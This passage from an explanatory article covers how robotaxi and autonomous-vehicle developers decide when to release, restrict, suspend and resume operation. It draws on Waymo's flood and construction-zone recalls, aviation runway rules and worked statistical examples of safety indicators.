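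Waymo also has its safety case written by a team that did not design or carry out the evaluation methods, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. All of these people work for the company, which gives them access to the data but exposes them to the same commercial pressure as everyone else there.

### Limiting a release

In Favarò and colleagues' account, the Safety Board can set conditions on a release as well as approve or reject it. It can exclude difficult driving conditions, such as dense fog, from the operational design domain. It can also introduce a version gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and decide how many of those miles to drive in each city.

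A mileage cap limits total harm. If a version would cause one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles limits the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1. The cap does not reduce a passenger's risk on each trip.

An operator can reduce a fleet's exposure to a condition by choosing where it drives, without changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives a total of 100,000 miles a week across two cities, and that roads are slippery for 1% of the miles in one and 10% in the other. An even split gives 5,500 slippery miles a week. Doing 90% of the driving in the drier city cuts that to 1,900.

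A gradual introduction reveals frequent problems but gives little information about rare ones. A hundred cars that each drive 145 miles a day, roughly the average that Waymo's recent totals imply, cover about 100,000 miles in a week. If nobody is hurt, the developer can be 95% confident that the injury rate is below one per 34,000 miles, a limit almost 40 times the human rate given earlier. Hard braking and wheel slip happen often enough to compare within a week, but a dry week gives almost no information about wet roads.

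### What outsiders cannot check

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets for the twelve criteria, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They also say that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one figure, so the reviewers use judgement to weigh the criteria together. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release.

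Judgement has an advantage over a weighted average, which could hide a terrible result on one criterion behind good results on the other eleven. But an outsider who learns that a version passed can't tell whether it passed easily, or whether another board would have approved it. Favarò and colleagues warn that the criteria are not sufficient without the company's wider safety management.

Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, publishes the outline of its safety case. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe for public roads, and the claims below it cover proficient driving, safe responses to faults, continuous improvement, resilience and trustworthiness. The outline includes more of the safety argument than Waymo's paper does, but less about who approves a release. Like Waymo's paper, it doesn't specify how much evidence was enough.

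The numbers are more open in aviation, at least for slippery runways. Under US airline rules, a jet may normally take off for an airport only if it could land and stop within 60% of the runway there. If the forecast suggests the runway will be wet or slippery, it must be 15% longer. A jet that can land and stop in 1,200 m therefore needs a 2,000 m runway in dry weather and 2,300 m in wet weather.

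Airports also update the premise during the day. In the American system, staff rate each third of a contaminated runway from 6 (dry) to 0 (practically no braking), and pilots report how well they could brake. The airport inspects the runway again if two "poor" reports in a row follow better ones, and closes it if a pilot reports no braking. This would be harder on public roads, since a robotaxi service has thousands of kilometres to inspect rather than a few. But a fleet operator could publish similar rules for its own braking reports.

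### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This happened in San Antonio, Texas, where the airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). The water carried the car into Salado Creek. About two weeks earlier, another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the same city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026).

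Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the event, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. According to the filing, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the vehicle may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The filing's field for the cause is blank.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude further conditions in which a flooded, higher-speed road was more likely. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April. In May, NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No such report appears to have become public by late November.

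Slowing down helps on a slippery road but does little about deep water. A car that weighs 2,200 kg and has an underbody area of 8 m² loses about 800 kg of load on its tyres for every 10 cm of water above the underbody. If no water has got in, the car floats at about 28 cm above the underbody, and its tyres then have no grip whatever the friction coefficient µ is. A speed limit is therefore not a suitable condition for every unmeasured quantity. For water of unknown depth, the conservative condition is to stop before entering it.

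### After the restrictions

The interim remedy relied on a new premise, that weather data and maps could identify dangerous roads in time. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) casts doubt on this premise, reporting that a Waymo in Atlanta drove into a flooded street after the update. The restrictions therefore did not keep every car out of floodwater, but the incident does not prove that they failed on the higher-speed roads covered by the recall, because the Atlanta street may not have been one.

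Waymo reopened its San Antonio service in stages. Pope (2026), in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, reported in May that the cars were driving there again without passengers. According to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026), passenger rides returned in September, after software updates that included floodwater detection, and the service opened to everyone in the city in October. Driving without passengers is a sensible first stage because it produces evidence at lower risk, though there is still some risk to other road users.

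On 18 November, a storm brought San Francisco 2.31 inches of rain. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand, then stopped service at about 11 am. At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, according to the city's mayor in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger waited half an hour in a flooded junction before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane. The following Monday, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 am, ahead of further storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

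### Indicators tied to a premise

A good indicator for testing a premise changes soon after the premise becomes false and before anyone is hurt. Crash counts are a poor test because crashes are rare, come too late, and mostly have nothing to do with the premise. UL 4600 uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case.

For the delivery vehicle and the Go2, a developer might choose these (all thresholds are invented):

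| Premise | Indicator | Restrict operation if |
|---|---|---|
| At most one braking test in 1,000 finds µ below 0.3 | Wheel slip in braking tests at 3 m/s² | five tests slip in a week |
| There is no ice while vehicles are out | Surface temperature on the coldest bridge | it falls below 3 °C |
| Motors shed heat in the yard as well as in the hall | Measured minus predicted motor temperature | the difference exceeds 4 °C for ten minutes |
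| Vehicles leave the road before it floods | Vehicles still out when water covers a lane | there is even one |

The heat indicator works best if the prediction uses the torques the robot recorded on that patrol. A large difference between the predicted and measured temperatures then points to sun, wind or something else the thermal model doesn't account for correctly. With simulated torques, it could also mean the simulated load was too low. The model's error indoors was about 1 °C, so a steady difference of 4 °C would be hard to dismiss as noise.

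Each indicator also needs a count of the times the event could have occurred. "No slips in March" means little if the vehicles made only twelve braking tests that month, all on dry afternoons.

### Suspending and resuming

The threshold of five slips comes from a trade-off. If the fleet makes 2,000 braking tests a week and the premise is true, it should see at most two slips on average. Treating slips as independent random events gives these figures:

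| Restrict after | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Chance of noticing a tripled rate in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 slips | 14% | 85% |
| 5 slips | 5% | 71% |
| 6 slips | 2% | 55% |

A threshold of five slips would cause two or three false alarms a year. In practice slips cluster, since one icy morning can produce several, but such conditions are also a good reason to stop driving. A developer who believes that false alarms do little harm compared with crashes should choose a threshold of four.

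Before release, the developer has to write down the threshold for restricting the fleet, because afterwards somebody can explain away almost any slip by blaming a worn tyre, fresh road paint or a test driver who braked too hard. The rule should also name a person who can restrict the fleet at once, before the cause is known.

A second Waymo recall shows such a sequence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that in April six of its cars in Phoenix had driven past closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. Its Field Safety Committee restricted motorway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The committee restricted motorway driving again the next day, almost three weeks before the Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo began sending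 new software to the cars on 16 June and began to resume motorway driving on 25 June.

In November, California barred Waymo from its motorways after further incidents in construction zones. Waymo stopped motorway driving nationwide and filed another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The article also describes a federal inquiry into an earlier update meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

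The restrictions in the spring came quickly. Resuming is harder, because it assumes that an update has fixed the problem. If the aim is fewer than one error in 1,000 construction zones, the zero-failure rule requires about 3,000 zones without an error. The June recall filing does not give the number of zones the updated cars had passed before they returned. A resumption rule could set that number in advance and count only encounters of the kind that caused the suspension.

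### When a fleet avoids the condition in question

A fleet that stays off the road in storms will have few failures in storms, because it drives few miles in them. Suppose roads are slippery for 5% of the miles a fleet would normally drive, and that the chance of a failure is one in 1,000 on a slippery mile and zero on any other. The fleet would have 50 failures per million miles if it drove in all weather, but only about five if it avoided 90% of the slippery miles.

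The lower rate is a real benefit as long as the vehicle stays off slippery roads. Using it to argue that the controller can handle those roads is misleading, because lifting the restriction would raise the rate almost tenfold. Comparing it with the rate for human drivers also unfairly favors the controller, as Koopman objected, unless analysts match the two records by weather.

Avoidance can also fail when it is most needed. The cars that got stuck in San Francisco were out in that storm even though the company had already reduced its fleet. A developer who relies on forecasts therefore needs a tested plan for vehicles still on the road when a forecast is wrong.

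To measure the bias, the developer can log every trip the fleet declined, with the reason and the weather, and report failure rates separately for each condition. To fill the gap in the data, the developer has to test in the avoided weather, on a closed track or with a safety driver and no passengers. Waymo launched in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times.

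A speed limit, like staying at home, can prevent the vehicle from gathering the evidence needed to relax the restriction. At 5.8 m/s, the delivery vehicle can stop within its 20 m by braking at 1 m/s². If it never brakes harder than that, even months of trips provide no support for raising the limit to 9.5 m/s. That requires a test in which someone brakes an empty vehicle at 3 m/s² in the wet.
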